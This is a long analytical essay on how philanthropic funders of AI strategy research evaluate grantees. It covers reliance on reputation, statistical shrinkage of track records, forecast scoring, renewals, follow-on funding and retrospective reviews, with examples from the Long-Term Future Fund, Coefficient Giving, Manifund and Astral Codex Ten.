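The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report, which covers $875,150 in grants, contains 21 unusually frank explanations. The manager most excited about a grant usually wrote its explanation. Oliver Habryka, who wrote most of them, said he tried to give the reasons that had actually persuaded him, even when others were easier to defend. In at least nine of the 21, a manager mentioned someone else's opinion of the applicant or the work.

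The table sorts the reasons for six of these grants and for Forethought. A dash means the evaluator gave no reason of that type.

| Grantee | Evaluator | Finished work | Influence | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Nanda | Had engaged with little of it | Coup research "somewhat influential" | People he respected, two funders, AI company staff |
| Forethought | Perez | – | New topics for his own research | – |
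| Forethought | Bates | Praised it in general | – | – |
| Shahar Avin, AI strategy | Matt Wage | Past work, including one report | – | Several people the fund trusted |
| Tegan McCaslin, AI strategy | Habryka | Looked at a little | – | Had earned trust in the field |
| Alex Turner, AI safety | Habryka | Liked his methods, doubted his topic | – | Safety researchers |
| Jacob L., forecasting | Habryka | Some essays and a conference | – | Two organisations that had investigated |
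| Connor Flexman, general research | Habryka | Nothing an outsider could verify | – | His collaborator and others |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Habryka | A surprising mathematical result | Projects that helped build the field | Other funders |

Only two of these six grants from 2019 were for AI strategy research. Matt Wage explained Avin's in two sentences, citing Avin's past work and recommendations from several people the fund trusted. Habryka recommended funding McCaslin because she had spent several years in the field and had recently left a research group, and he thought helping someone who had already earned trust find the right job would take fewer resources than starting with a stranger. The little he had read of her research looked thorough, but he wrote that this was not why he recommended the grant. If she applied again in six months, he would want to read much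 more of her work first. This is a reasonable use of a small grant, since the fund would have new work to read before deciding on a second one.

Habryka admired the way Turner had taught himself by reviewing mathematics textbooks in public and asking for criticism. But he thought Turner's topic, how to measure and limit an AI system's effects on its surroundings, was very unlikely to help with the central problems of AI safety. Other researchers he trusted were excited about it, and he doubted that he would have recommended the grant, or at least so large a grant, without them. He said he had not spent enough time on the subject to put much weight on his own view. He was probably wise to defer to them, but the people who really judged the research are therefore unnamed, and a reader cannot tell what they liked about it.

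Habryka, who lived in the same house as Flexman, had never seen clear evidence of Flexman's judgement that an outsider could verify. The strongest recommendation came from John Salvatier, who wanted to hire Flexman. Salvatier therefore had an interest in the grant, but he would also have suffered if Flexman turned out to be no good. Habryka did not assess Jacob L.'s project in detail because two other organisations had already done so. The fund would have had no way of noticing if those organisations had also relied on somebody else's opinion.

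A good record can also go out of date. The largest grant of the round, $150,000, went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Habryka thought its past workshops had done a lot of good, but most of the people responsible had left or stepped back, and he doubted the organisation could maintain their quality without them. The same problem would arise if a think tank lost the two people who wrote its best reports.

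The Long-Term Future Fund still used similar evidence in 2023, when Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh published a list of invented but typical grants, ranked by how much money the fund would need before it made them. Even with only $100,000, the fund would support a "highly-recommended" computer science graduate. A similar graduate who had produced little with an earlier grant would get money only if the fund raised far more than it expected.

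### Judging the advocate instead of the campaign

Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former research director at the Open Society Institute, argued in 2011 that funders of political advocacy should mostly evaluate people and organisations. They made the case in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The argument goes roughly like this:

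1. Luck and timing affect political results so much that a campaign's success or failure is weak evidence of its quality.
2. Many organisations contribute to any success, so nobody can reliably credit one of them.
3. Opponents adapt, so a tactic that worked in one campaign may fail in the next.
4. What lasts from one campaign to another is an organisation's ability to notice changes and respond to them.
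5. People who work on the same policy can tell which organisations have this ability and which have influence.
6. Funders should therefore evaluate the organisation over many years, and not the single campaign.

Teles and Schmitt use two American campaigns to support the claims about luck and shared credit. Advocates of health care reform and of limits on carbon emissions both spent many years and large sums, and used similar strategies. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. Advocates also once impressed members of Congress by flooding them with phone calls, but this tactic became nearly useless when everyone started using it.

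They offer much less evidence that insiders judge one another well. They write that members of a policy network "generally do develop reasonably accurate assessments" of whom to trust, but they cite no test of this. They admit that rivals may be too harsh, friends too generous, and everyone inclined to exaggerate their own importance. They propose that funders employ staff who stay close to the politics for years and learn how far to trust each source. They also admire conservative foundations whose staff spent much of their time reading what their grantees wrote. So even in advocacy, they do not expect funders to rely on reputation alone.

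The argument also has an internal tension, because if luck decides which campaigns succeed, it also helps decide which organisations people admire. Teles and Schmitt can reply that luck averages out over a long record and a wide range of grants. But few AI strategy groups have existed for long, and the funder of a new one can't wait ten years for that record.

Luck and shared credit also matter in research, as the history of the chip bill showed, but adapting opponents matter less. Opponents can learn to counter a lobbying tactic, but a sound argument about whether smugglers can fake a chip's location stays sound even if Nvidia dislikes it. New technology might make the argument obsolete, but an engineer can check that. A single report is therefore easier to evaluate than a single campaign, so a funder has less excuse for judging a report only by who wrote it.

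The larger problem is that advocacy and research have different goals. Teles and Schmitt say that funders of advocacy are really paying for influence. If policymakers listen to an advocacy group, it has already achieved part of what its funder wanted. The funder of a strategy report also wants the report to be right. A group that persuaded every AI company to adopt a mistaken safety plan would be a very effective advocate, but its research would have done harm. Its reputation might be excellent for years, because the best judges of its influence would be the people it had persuaded.

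Many grantees do both research and advocacy. Forethought, for example, has researchers who study AI-enabled coups and a separate team that tries to get companies and governments to act on the findings. The argument from advocacy applies quite well to that team. A funder could also use the framework in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy*, which rates a campaign on nine conditions, including good timing and effective champions, and is meant to supplement expert judgement. These conditions help predict whether a policy will be adopted, but not whether it would make an AI catastrophe less likely. To judge that, the funder still has to ask somebody to read the research.

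### What success and fame add

Science funding can be used to measure how much past success helps people, apart from their ability. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch program for recent PhD graduates. The program ranked applicants by their review scores and funded everyone above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff had nearly identical scores, so chance largely determined which of them won. If the winners later did better, the grant was a more likely cause than talent.

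Of the applicants who just made the cutoff for a first grant of €250,000, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those who just missed it. Over eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much later funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000 excluding the first grant. By 2018, 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the narrow losers. But Bol and colleagues found no sign that the grant had increased the winners' publications or citations.

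Part of the gap arose because only 40% of the losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners. These figures imply that 25% of the losers who applied were successful (10 out of 40), compared with 44% of the winners who applied (26 out of 59). If the winners who applied had succeeded only as often as the losers, about 15% of all winners would have won a mid-career grant, rather than 26%. The other 11 percentage points came from their higher success rate. The first grant may have impressed reviewers, or the money may have given winners time to write better proposals. Bol and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and the losers who applied again may have differed from the winners who did.

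The Dutch result is probably at the high end. Later data from six funders in Europe and North America show a much smaller gap between narrow winners and narrow losers. The gap seems to arise mainly because funded researchers apply again more often, and there is no clear sign that reviewers give them better scores.

In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues tested the effect of a name more directly. They sent reviewers a finance paper that a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher had written together. Some reviewers saw only the laureate's name, some only the novice's, and some neither. Of those who saw the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw the novice's.

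Being swayed by a name can be rational. A reviewer can't check every calculation, and might reasonably expect a laureate to have made fewer mistakes. But the experiment suggests that reading finished work may not give a funder an independent check on reputation. An evaluator who admires MacAskill may read a Forethought paper more generously than she would read the same paper by a student. If she then recommends the paper to other people, her recommendation partly reflects MacAskill's reputation.

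A funder could remove the names from a finished report before sending it to a reader. AI strategy is a small field, and a reader who works in it might guess who wrote the report, so this would work best with outside readers, such as an economist asked to check a model of AI progress. Removing names would be less useful for a proposal, because the funder needs to know whether the applicant can carry out the plan.

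### How much to discount a good record

Even an honest record contains luck, and evaluators should discount it for that reason. Suppose a funder scores groups on their past success, and 30% of the variation in the scores comes from lasting differences in skill. The other 70% comes from luck, such as publishing a report in the week when a senator happened to want one. If the luck does not carry over, the best prediction of a group's next score, measured in standard deviations from the average, is

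predicted score = 0.3 × past score

A group whose record is two standard deviations above average has a predicted score only 0.6 standard deviations above average. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage because it moves the estimate towards the average. If scores follow a bell curve, the group's past score is higher than about 98% of the others, but its predicted score is higher than only about 73%. The group has roughly a one in four chance of scoring below average next time.

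The record is still useful, because the group would do better than one with an average record about two times out of three. If both asked for the same amount and the funder knew nothing else, it should choose the group with the better record. But it should not give that group ten times as much money just because its record looks ten times as impressive.

A longer record needs less discounting. If skill explains 30% of the variation in single projects, it explains 63% of the variation in averages of four independent projects, by the same formula that applies to averaging reviewers. But Forethought's 20 papers are not 20 independent projects, because the same few people wrote many of them and a reader impressed by the first would probably judge the rest more kindly.

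The 30% is invented, and a strategy funder has no good way to replace it with a real figure. If the funder had an outcome metric, it could score the same groups in two periods and calculate the correlation between the scores. On the assumptions above, that correlation equals the share that comes from skill. An investor can do this with fund managers' returns.

In AI strategy, the scores would have to be opinions about how successful each group was, and opinions also persist for reasons other than skill. Suppose 10% of the variation in opinions reflects the quality of the research, 50% reflects a lasting reputation unrelated to quality, and 40% is chance. The correlation between two periods would be 0.6. A funder might conclude that 60% of success is skill, and predict a score of 1.2 for a group that had scored 2. The funder would be right about next year's opinions, but only 0.2 of that 1.2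 would come from the quality of the research, and collecting more opinions from the same people would never reveal the mistake. Later grants from other funders have the same weakness as a measure of success, since those funders may be responding to the same reputation.

### What reputation is good for

Checking an applicant's reputation with a few phone calls costs far less than evaluating their work. If the Long-Term Future Fund had paid $2,000 for a careful outside reading of each application it received in the year to March 2023, it would have spent nearly $1.8 million, about a fifth of what it gave away. For a $10,000 grant that is unlikely to do harm, a few calls may be all the investigation that makes sense. Cost is a weaker reason to rely on reputation in the case of Nanda's $200,000 to Forethought, since a few days of reading would have cost little in comparison.

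Reputation also draws on knowledge that applicants don't publish. Colleagues know who finishes projects, who admits mistakes and who takes credit for other people's work. Teles and Schmitt point out that advocates may reveal their difficulties only to people they trust deeply, so a stranger may not learn about them from a questionnaire.

People who expect to need references have a reason to behave well. Zhang wrote that signs of deceit would count against a borderline applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund, and so would rumours of bad conduct too minor to investigate formally. This could stop a dishonest person from moving from one funder to the next. But an applicant who never hears the rumour can't answer it, even if it is false.

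These advantages mostly concern conduct, which colleagues can observe many times. Habryka thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's staff had shown integrity because they worked on AI safety when it offered neither money nor status. Their choice reasonably suggests good motives, but it is much weaker evidence that their research will succeed, although Habryka also took it as a reason to trust their decisions when he could not follow them. Reputation can help a funder avoid dishonest or unreliable people, but honest, reliable people can still be wrong about how an AI catastrophe would happen.

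### Newcomers and dissenters

A newcomer has little finished work, no influence and few people to recommend her. When Habryka explained the grant to McCaslin, he accepted that an equally skilled outsider would need a few years to understand the community and show that people could trust her. Evaluators can also overlook good people for simpler reasons, such as a language barrier. In his comments on a grant to a group in Moscow, Habryka was somewhat concerned that he had not heard of any major insights or unusually talented people from the group, but he suspected that this was largely because he did not read Russian.

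Shrinkage suggests that funders should be less wary of newcomers than they are. If new groups are as skilled on average as established ones, a newcomer's predicted score is 0, compared with 0.6 for the group with the outstanding record. That gap is much smaller than the difference in their reputations. New groups may be worse on average, because the weak ones have not yet closed. A funder can test a newcomer with a small first grant. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, gave Ozzie Gooen $20,000 for his forecasting software before it gave him $70,000 in April 2019.

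Rejected newcomers may also give up before anyone discovers the rejection was a mistake. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that those who narrowly missed do not conclude they have no chance. This takes almost no extra work when a funder already has the scores.

Dissenters have a different problem, which is that they often disagree with the people whose opinions count most. Consulting others can protect a project from one evaluator's doubts, as it did for Turner, but only if people the evaluator trusts already admire it. Someone who thinks most of the field is mistaken may have no such admirers. A researcher who knows this has reason to choose a safer topic or soften her conclusions, and the funder will then see more agreement than there is.

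A funder could ask a dissenter's opponents whether the dissenter has described the opposing argument accurately and raised any objections that need an answer, rather than whether they would recommend the dissenter. Kokotajlo could answer those questions about Thorstad, even though he could hardly endorse Thorstad's view that an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

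## Checking grants after the money is spent

A funder that judges applicants by their records can also examine its own record. Funders do this by scoring forecasts that investigators wrote in advance, deciding whether to renew each grant, checking who else has since funded the grantee, and occasionally reviewing a batch of old grants. All four methods produce results within a few years, but some would produce the same result whether the research was right or wrong.

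### Forecasts

Open Philanthropy's internal write-ups had an optional section for predictions, where an investigator entered an event, a date and a probability. After that date, the investigator marked the prediction true or false. One of Muehlhauser's internal reasons for doing this, which Open Philanthropy has quoted, was that the funder might never know whether its money had caused a grantee to succeed, but it could at least check whether the events it predicted had happened about as often as it expected.

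*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analyses the results for all the funder's programs, not just AI. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false. Of those 743, 382 had come true.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as her probabilities imply, and still not help a funder choose between grants. Suppose ten think tanks each promise a report within a year, and five deliver. An investigator who gave all ten a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but she rated every think tank the same. A second investigator gave five of them an 80% chance and the other five 20%. Four of the first five delivered, and one of the others did. He is perfectly calibrated too, but his forecasts also have resolution, meaning that they separate the events that happen from those that don't.

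The Brier score reflects both qualities. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The first investigator scores 0.5², or 0.25. The second has a squared error of 0.04 on eight forecasts and 0.64 on two, for an average of 0.16. The difference of 0.09 is the second investigator's resolution. It equals the average squared distance between how often events happened in each of his groups (80% and 20%) and how often they happened overall (50%).

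Open Philanthropy's mean score was 0.217, not much better than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. Its resolution was 0.037 out of a maximum of 0.25, which shows some ability to tell grants apart, but not much. An investigator would get the same resolution by sorting predictions into two equal piles, one in which 69% come true and one in which 31% do. Muehlhauser's explanation was that people can become well calibrated just by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but resolution requires research into each question. Investigators made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes.

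Calibration was reasonably good except at the highest confidence levels. Staff made eight predictions with more than 90% confidence, and only slightly more than half came true, which implies five. If each had a 95% chance of coming true, five or fewer would do so less than 1% of the time. At the low end, events that staff gave about a 6% chance happened 12% of the time.

Prieto gives reasons to be cautious about even this modest result. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and could read an ambiguous one generously without noticing. Staff also hadn't scored 487 predictions that were already due. If those had an average Brier score of 0.30, the combined score would be 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. There is no particular reason to expect the unscored predictions to be that bad, but they aren't a random sample. The analysis also predates most of the growth in the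 funder's AI giving.

Few of Prieto's examples concern the quality of research. Investigators predicted that a grantee would hire analysts within three months, or have staff in at least two European countries. One gave an 80% chance that "we will want to renew" the grant, which the investigator would help bring about. Another gave a 75% chance that an expert the funder trusted would consider the grantee's work very good after two years. This kind of prediction is the most useful for strategy research because the expert may read the reports. The funder could strengthen it by naming the expert at the start and having a colleague collect the answer.

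The Brier score is also poorly suited to hits-based giving. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of a huge success and the investigator says 2%. Her error adds 0.0064 to her expected score, as much as saying 58% when the true chance is 50%. But the first mistake makes a grant look a fifth as valuable as it is, while the second makes one look only 16% more valuable. An investigator could have an excellent score while badly misjudging the few grants that matter most.

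### Renewal

Many of the overdue predictions had not been scored because investigators at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, usually scored them when a grant came up for renewal. In *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, Davis (2018) recalled that staff had once assumed they would conduct and publish an in-depth review of every grant. By 2018, the funder expected that most grants would not change how investigators think about giving. For example, if a grant with a 50% chance of working fails, the investigator need not change her mind about anything.

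A funder can reasonably blame bad luck when one grant fails, but that explanation may not hold for a group of grants. If an investigator gave 20 grants a 50% chance each and only five worked, the chance of five or fewer successes would have been about 2% if the estimates were right. Someone who reviews the grants one at a time, as each comes up for renewal, could excuse all 15 failures.

Renewal is still the main review that most grants receive, because it forces somebody to decide. The grantee has to report what it did and say what it would do with more money, and the investigator has to write a new case. A grant that nobody proposes to renew lacks this deadline. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it planned to conduct an in-depth review after three years and consider renewal. The main questions were whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing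 AI risk, and whether the partnership was helping it to become one. These were unusually ambitious questions because they concerned outcomes rather than whether the grantee had hired the staff it promised. Magnuson (2022), in *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, looked for a published version and asked other readers whether there was one.

The investigator who recommended the first grant often handles the renewal. She is usually the grantee's main contact at the funder, and she understands her old predictions well enough to score them. A new investigator would need weeks to learn this. But the first investigator is judging her own choice, mostly using information from people who want the money. She may also know that refusing would put several of them out of work, which she didn't have to consider the first time.

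Whether to renew a grant is also a different question from whether the last grant succeeded. A funder might rightly refuse more money to a think tank whose last report was excellent if the people who wrote it have left. It might also rightly renew a group's grant after the group's first study failed through bad luck. Someone who counts renewals as successes and refusals as failures would get both cases wrong. A renewal can also come too early to reflect any results, as when IAPS received its second grant three months after its first.

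Renewal decisions now involve much larger sums. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving lists renewals as one of the three main things its AI team funds, with a special focus on expanding the best performers. Its 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says it has shortened investigations and that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. The same post announces a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which publishes data and forecasts about AI progress. This is more than double what Coefficient Giving had given Epoch over the previous four years.

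Two grantmakers, Catherine Brewer and Muehlhauser, recommended the Epoch renewal, so it did not rest on one person's opinion. Epoch's work is easier to check than most strategy research because some of its older estimates concern things that have since happened. The announcement describes what Epoch will do with the money but not how accurate those estimates were. A funder about to spend $68 million has good reason to check their accuracy, which anyone with access to the estimates could do.

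### Follow-on funding

Other funders' later decisions look like a more independent check, because the people who make them did not choose the original grant. Manifund has made the boldest claim for this kind of evidence. In August 2023 four of its regrantors gave about $143,000 to the group that became Timaeus, for a six-month project on how structure forms inside neural networks during training. The project was technical research, but a strategy group could attract follow-on funding in the same way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus $455,000 later that year, and Coefficient Giving gave it $3.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new AI alignment organisation, and Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million.

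Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calculates what the regrantors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup:

1. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million.
2. It divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives a 53-fold return.
3. It multiplies the regrantors' $143,000 by 53, which gives $7.6 million. This is more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regrantors had given away in total.

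The 20% is a guess. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but Manifund acknowledged that much of the credit might belong to Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, who did not come from Timaeus. The $160 million is a maximum, because $52 million of it depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Counting only the guaranteed $108 million reduces the return to 36-fold and the regrantors' stake to about $5.2 million, which no longer clearly exceeds the cost of the whole program.

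The calculation also leaves out dilution. An investor's share of a startup shrinks whenever the company sells new shares. Manifund assumes Timaeus would have sold the same proportion of itself every year. If that proportion were a fifth, three more rounds would have left the 2023 donors with about half their original share, and a 27-fold return. Part of any return also reflects how much money has entered the field. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety is on course to rise about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, so a group that kept its share of that spending would seem to have become six times as valuable.

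Even a more careful calculation would treat a grant as a return, when it is a cost. An investor who sells her shares at a profit has the money, but Coefficient Giving's $160 million will pay for research that Resolution mostly hasn't done yet, and nobody knows whether it will make AI safer. Coefficient Giving was Resolution's only funder at first, and it confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The 53-fold return therefore measures how early the regrantors agreed with one larger funder, and how much that funder then decided to spend. Follow-on funding from Coefficient Giving can't show whether Coefficient Giving's own judgment was right. If it has overrated this line of research, the regrantors made the same mistake three years earlier, and the return is still 53-fold.

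The later decisions were not independent of the first one either. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, reports that Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, is "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support helped the group win money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. In *Why self fund your regranting*, Manifund also says that the regrantors' published reasons were helpful evidence when Timaeus applied to larger funders. A small early grant can therefore help a group win the later funding that seems to confirm the grant was a good choice, much as a first grant helped the narrow winners in the Dutch science program.

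Manifund might reply that this is the impact it wants. But if the regrants caused the later grants, those grants are weak evidence that the regrantors judged Timaeus correctly. If Timaeus would have received the money anyway, the regrantors judged well but changed less. Richardson, who works for Manifund, thought that Timaeus would probably have got its other early funding regardless, and that the regrants helped it start several months sooner. Starting sooner is a real benefit, but a much smaller one than a share of the credit for everything the group did afterwards.

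Follow-on funding is still arguably a test of foresight. In 2023 the regrantors were judging a plan, but by 2025 Coefficient Giving could read the papers Timaeus had published since. A regrantor who can predict what better-informed funders will think in two years probably knows something, even if those funders are sometimes wrong. Evan Hubinger, the main regrantor, had mentored Hoogland, so the relevant knowledge here was fairly clearly his firsthand knowledge of Hoogland.

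As an invented example, suppose 30% of early projects are good, and a large funder later supports 60% of the good ones and 20% of the rest. A project that wins its support then has a 56% chance of being good. Now suppose a regrantor's public praise raises those rates to 70% and 40%, because the large funder gives it some weight. The chance falls to 43%. That is still above 30%, so the later grant remains evidence of quality, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if the praise had not influenced the funder.

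Rewarding regrantors for follow-on funding would make the problem worse. A commenter on Manifund's argument suggested that a large funder that supports a group should repay the small funders who supported it first, much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund repays its speculators. Small funders would then stop waiting for Coefficient Giving to pay, but they would have less reason to support applicants it is likely to reject. In strategy research, those applicants may include people who think Coefficient Giving's strategy is mistaken.

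The later funder may also disappear. Scott Alexander gives small grants through his blog, Astral Codex Ten, for projects from drug development to AI policy. In *ACX Grants Project Updates* from 2022, he noted that several grantees had gone on to win much larger grants from the FTX Future Fund. He thought this might be the most important result of his program, since those grants moved more money than his own. FTX collapsed that year. The money had partly reflected how much FTX seemed to have, though the collapse does not mean that the projects were bad.

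### Reviews of old grants

The most direct check is to look at what happened to each grant in a group. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, did this for two rounds of grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, at least two years after they were made. The review was Ozzie Gooen's idea, and Gooen's forecasting software had received $70,000 in one of those rounds. Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000 in total, where he saw a possible conflict of interest, and rated the other 23.

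| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If the six grants that Sempere could not rate all did too, the figure would be 74%. Those six received more than a third of the money. He had relied on brief searches of Google and two online forums, and at first he took finding nothing as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of these grantees, he learned that some had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

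Sempere published only two of his individual assessments. One was of Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment and had received $39,000. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but he thought its value probably depended on whether the videos had produced researchers, donors or some wider change, and he could not tell whether they had. The other was of the community centre in Moscow that Habryka had found hard to judge without Russian. Sempere did not read Russian either, and relied on what the organiser told him.

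So the ratings mostly describe whether grantees did what they had said they would, and whether people noticed. They do not separate strategy research from the rest. The fund had paid for Avin's and McCaslin's work on AI strategy in the April 2019 round, but Sempere did not publish a rating for either. He kept his full evaluation private because a mistaken review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. He showed it to some of the fund's managers, and a few found it at least somewhat useful, but outsiders cannot check his ratings against the work.

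He found a 30% to 40% success rate intuitively disappointing, but thought it might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. A fund that aims for a few big successes could do well with a low success rate if one grant achieved more than the other 22 combined. The counts don't show whether one did, because "more successful than expected" could describe either a slightly better report or a transformed field.

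Manifund's reviews cover fewer grants, selected differently. Richardson picked three regrants he liked and three he thought were poor fits for the program, and called his opinions low-confidence. His complaints were mostly about whether Manifund was the right source of money. For example, Dan Hendrycks had given $250,000 of his regranting budget to a publishing project of the Center for AI Safety, which he runs. The project became AI Frontiers, the publication that later covered smuggled chips. Richardson admired the articles but thought that a donor who wanted to support Hendrycks's organisation could have given it money directly. Hendrycks disputed the grant's inclusion in the review, partly because the site was only two weeks old.

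Three of the six regrants funded work close to strategy research, on AI policy or public debate about it. They went to AI Frontiers; SaferAI, a French group that rates how well AI companies manage risk; and ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. Richardson worried that SaferAI was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders. Adam Gleave, the regrantor who had given it $100,000, still supported it because he considered it one of very few policy groups to have gained any traction in the European Union. Neither discussed whether SaferAI's ratings were accurate.

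Richardson had some evidence of ChinaTalk's quality. Its subscribers had risen from 26,000 to 51,000 since the first regrant, but he was more impressed that it had covered DeepSeek well before the company surprised most Western observers in January 2025. A growing audience does not show that a newsletter is right. Early coverage of something that turned out to matter is better evidence, because DeepSeek might have remained unimportant. One good call could still be luck, so a fairer test would also count the Chinese companies ChinaTalk covered that never became important.

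A year later, Manifund (2026) published a list of six successes while raising money for its next round, with Timaeus first. It appealed to hits-based giving, arguing that a handful of very good grants would be enough to show that regranting is worthwhile. It had asked Claude, an AI model, to rank all its past regrants, and all six successes were in Claude's top eight.

The argument is partly right, since one great success can outweigh many failures as long as none of them did serious harm. But a list of successes cannot show that the regrantors chose well. If any early grant has a 2% chance of spectacular success, however carelessly the donor picks it, a program that makes 100 such grants has an 87% chance of at least one. To show skill, Manifund would need more successes than a careless donor with the same budget, and checking that requires a count of every regrant. Manifund publishes a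 full list, so somebody could do for it what Sempere did for the Long-Term Future Fund.

Alexander's reviews come closest to covering everything. In 2022 he asked his first group of grantees to rate their progress out of 10, where 5 meant about as well as expected. The average was 6.5. He recognized that the grantees might have been too modest when they applied or too generous in their ratings, or that their work might really have gone better than expected, but self-ratings cannot show which explanation is right.

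Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* followed up on 73 projects, which had cost about $3 million, and reported failures as well as successes. About 17 grantees sent no update, and Scott Alexander looked for public traces of most of them. He found nothing about two, one of which was supposed to produce a guide to achieving political change. Two others had returned the money. He also admitted his own errors, including a grant for open-source vaccines whose disappointing results he thought he should have predicted.

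Alexander was most impressed by the lobbying groups, especially Good Ancestors, which works on AI safety policy in Australia. It had given evidence to the Australian Senate alongside Google, Microsoft and Facebook. He thought its influence on the government might be worth a substantial part of what he had spent on all his grants. But he wondered whether lobbyists are simply better than scientists at sounding successful, and whether politicians encourage everyone they meet. Other grantmakers had told him about a lobbying group that looked excellent but might be doing net harm by drawing attention away from better ones.

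Alexander found research harder to assess. One grant had paid for a survey on whether people approve of deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines. The team published the survey in a scientific journal, and Alexander thought the paper was great. He still could not tell whether it would change anyone's mind, "even now when we know exactly what the end product was". A funder of AI strategy reports would have the same problem, and may also have no journal reviewers to check the methods.

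One of his conclusions does bear directly on how to choose grants. When he liked an idea but doubted it would lead to anything beyond an interesting intermediate result, the doubt almost always proved correct. This would be stronger evidence if he had written down a probability each time, because donors easily remember their doubts as clearer than they were. The same doubt applies to much strategy research, and a funder that recorded it before each grant would eventually learn how seriously to take it.

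None of these reviews followed up with rejected applicants. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested asking them whether they had made progress without the grant. Their answers would help show what the money added and would reveal good projects that the funder had missed. The Long-Term Future Fund left more than 600 applications unfunded in the year to March 2023. It could start with those that scored just below its threshold, because they were the most similar to the ones it funded.

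## Funders and regranting programs since 2023

When two funders back the same think tank, the second grant is evidence of the think tank's quality only if the second funder judged it independently. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI strategy research, and other funders can act as a check on it only to the extent that they judge independently of it and of each other. Most of these other funders are new. The FTX Future Fund pioneered regranting before FTX collapsed in 2022, Manifund adopted the practice in 2023, and two more programs that accept strategy work opened in 2026.

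### Who pays in late 2026

| Funder | Latest sums | AI strategy research |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $600 million from its main donors in fiscal 2025, for all causes | Yes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3 million recommended in 2025; $20–40 million planned for 2026 | Yes, about a fifth of the 2025 total |
| Lightcone Commons | $15–25 million expected in its first round, autumn 2026 | Open to it |
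| Manifund regranting | $2.0 million from April 2025 to June 2026 | Yes, about a fifth |
| Transformative AI Fund | Started in August 2026 with about $1 million | Yes, a main focus |
| Longview Philanthropy | Rarely considers grants under $200,000 | Considers it |
| Anthropic's founders | Pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price | Not yet clear |

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, though it now advises other donors too. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's fortune at $11 billion in late 2025, with roughly another $10 billion in the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. The AI program funds governance and policy work as well as technical research, according to Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*. Its two largest known grants of 2026, to Resolution and Epoch AI, totaled as much as $228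 million, more than six times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025.

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving also invited people to found new AI safety organisations through *Project Tailwind*, which offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* describes it as a call for technical safety and "the surrounding infrastructure", so strategy groups may get less from it than from the main program.

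The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $29 million for AI in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). It recommended about $7.2 million for the dozen organisations on its list that mainly study AI strategy, governance or policy. The largest of these recommendations was $2 million for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast. For 2026, the fund planned to give $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds.

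Lightspeed Grants used the same S-process for a 2023 round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reported the recommendations from that round together with its own, partly because its speculators had already funded some of the same projects.

Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, started Lightcone Commons in 2026. It applies the S-process to many donors at once. Each donor chooses which evaluators to follow and how closely, and donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Jaan Tallinn, Moskovitz, the ARM Fund and several anonymous donors joined the first round, according to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Recommendations were due around 23 October, and further rounds were to follow roughly every three months.

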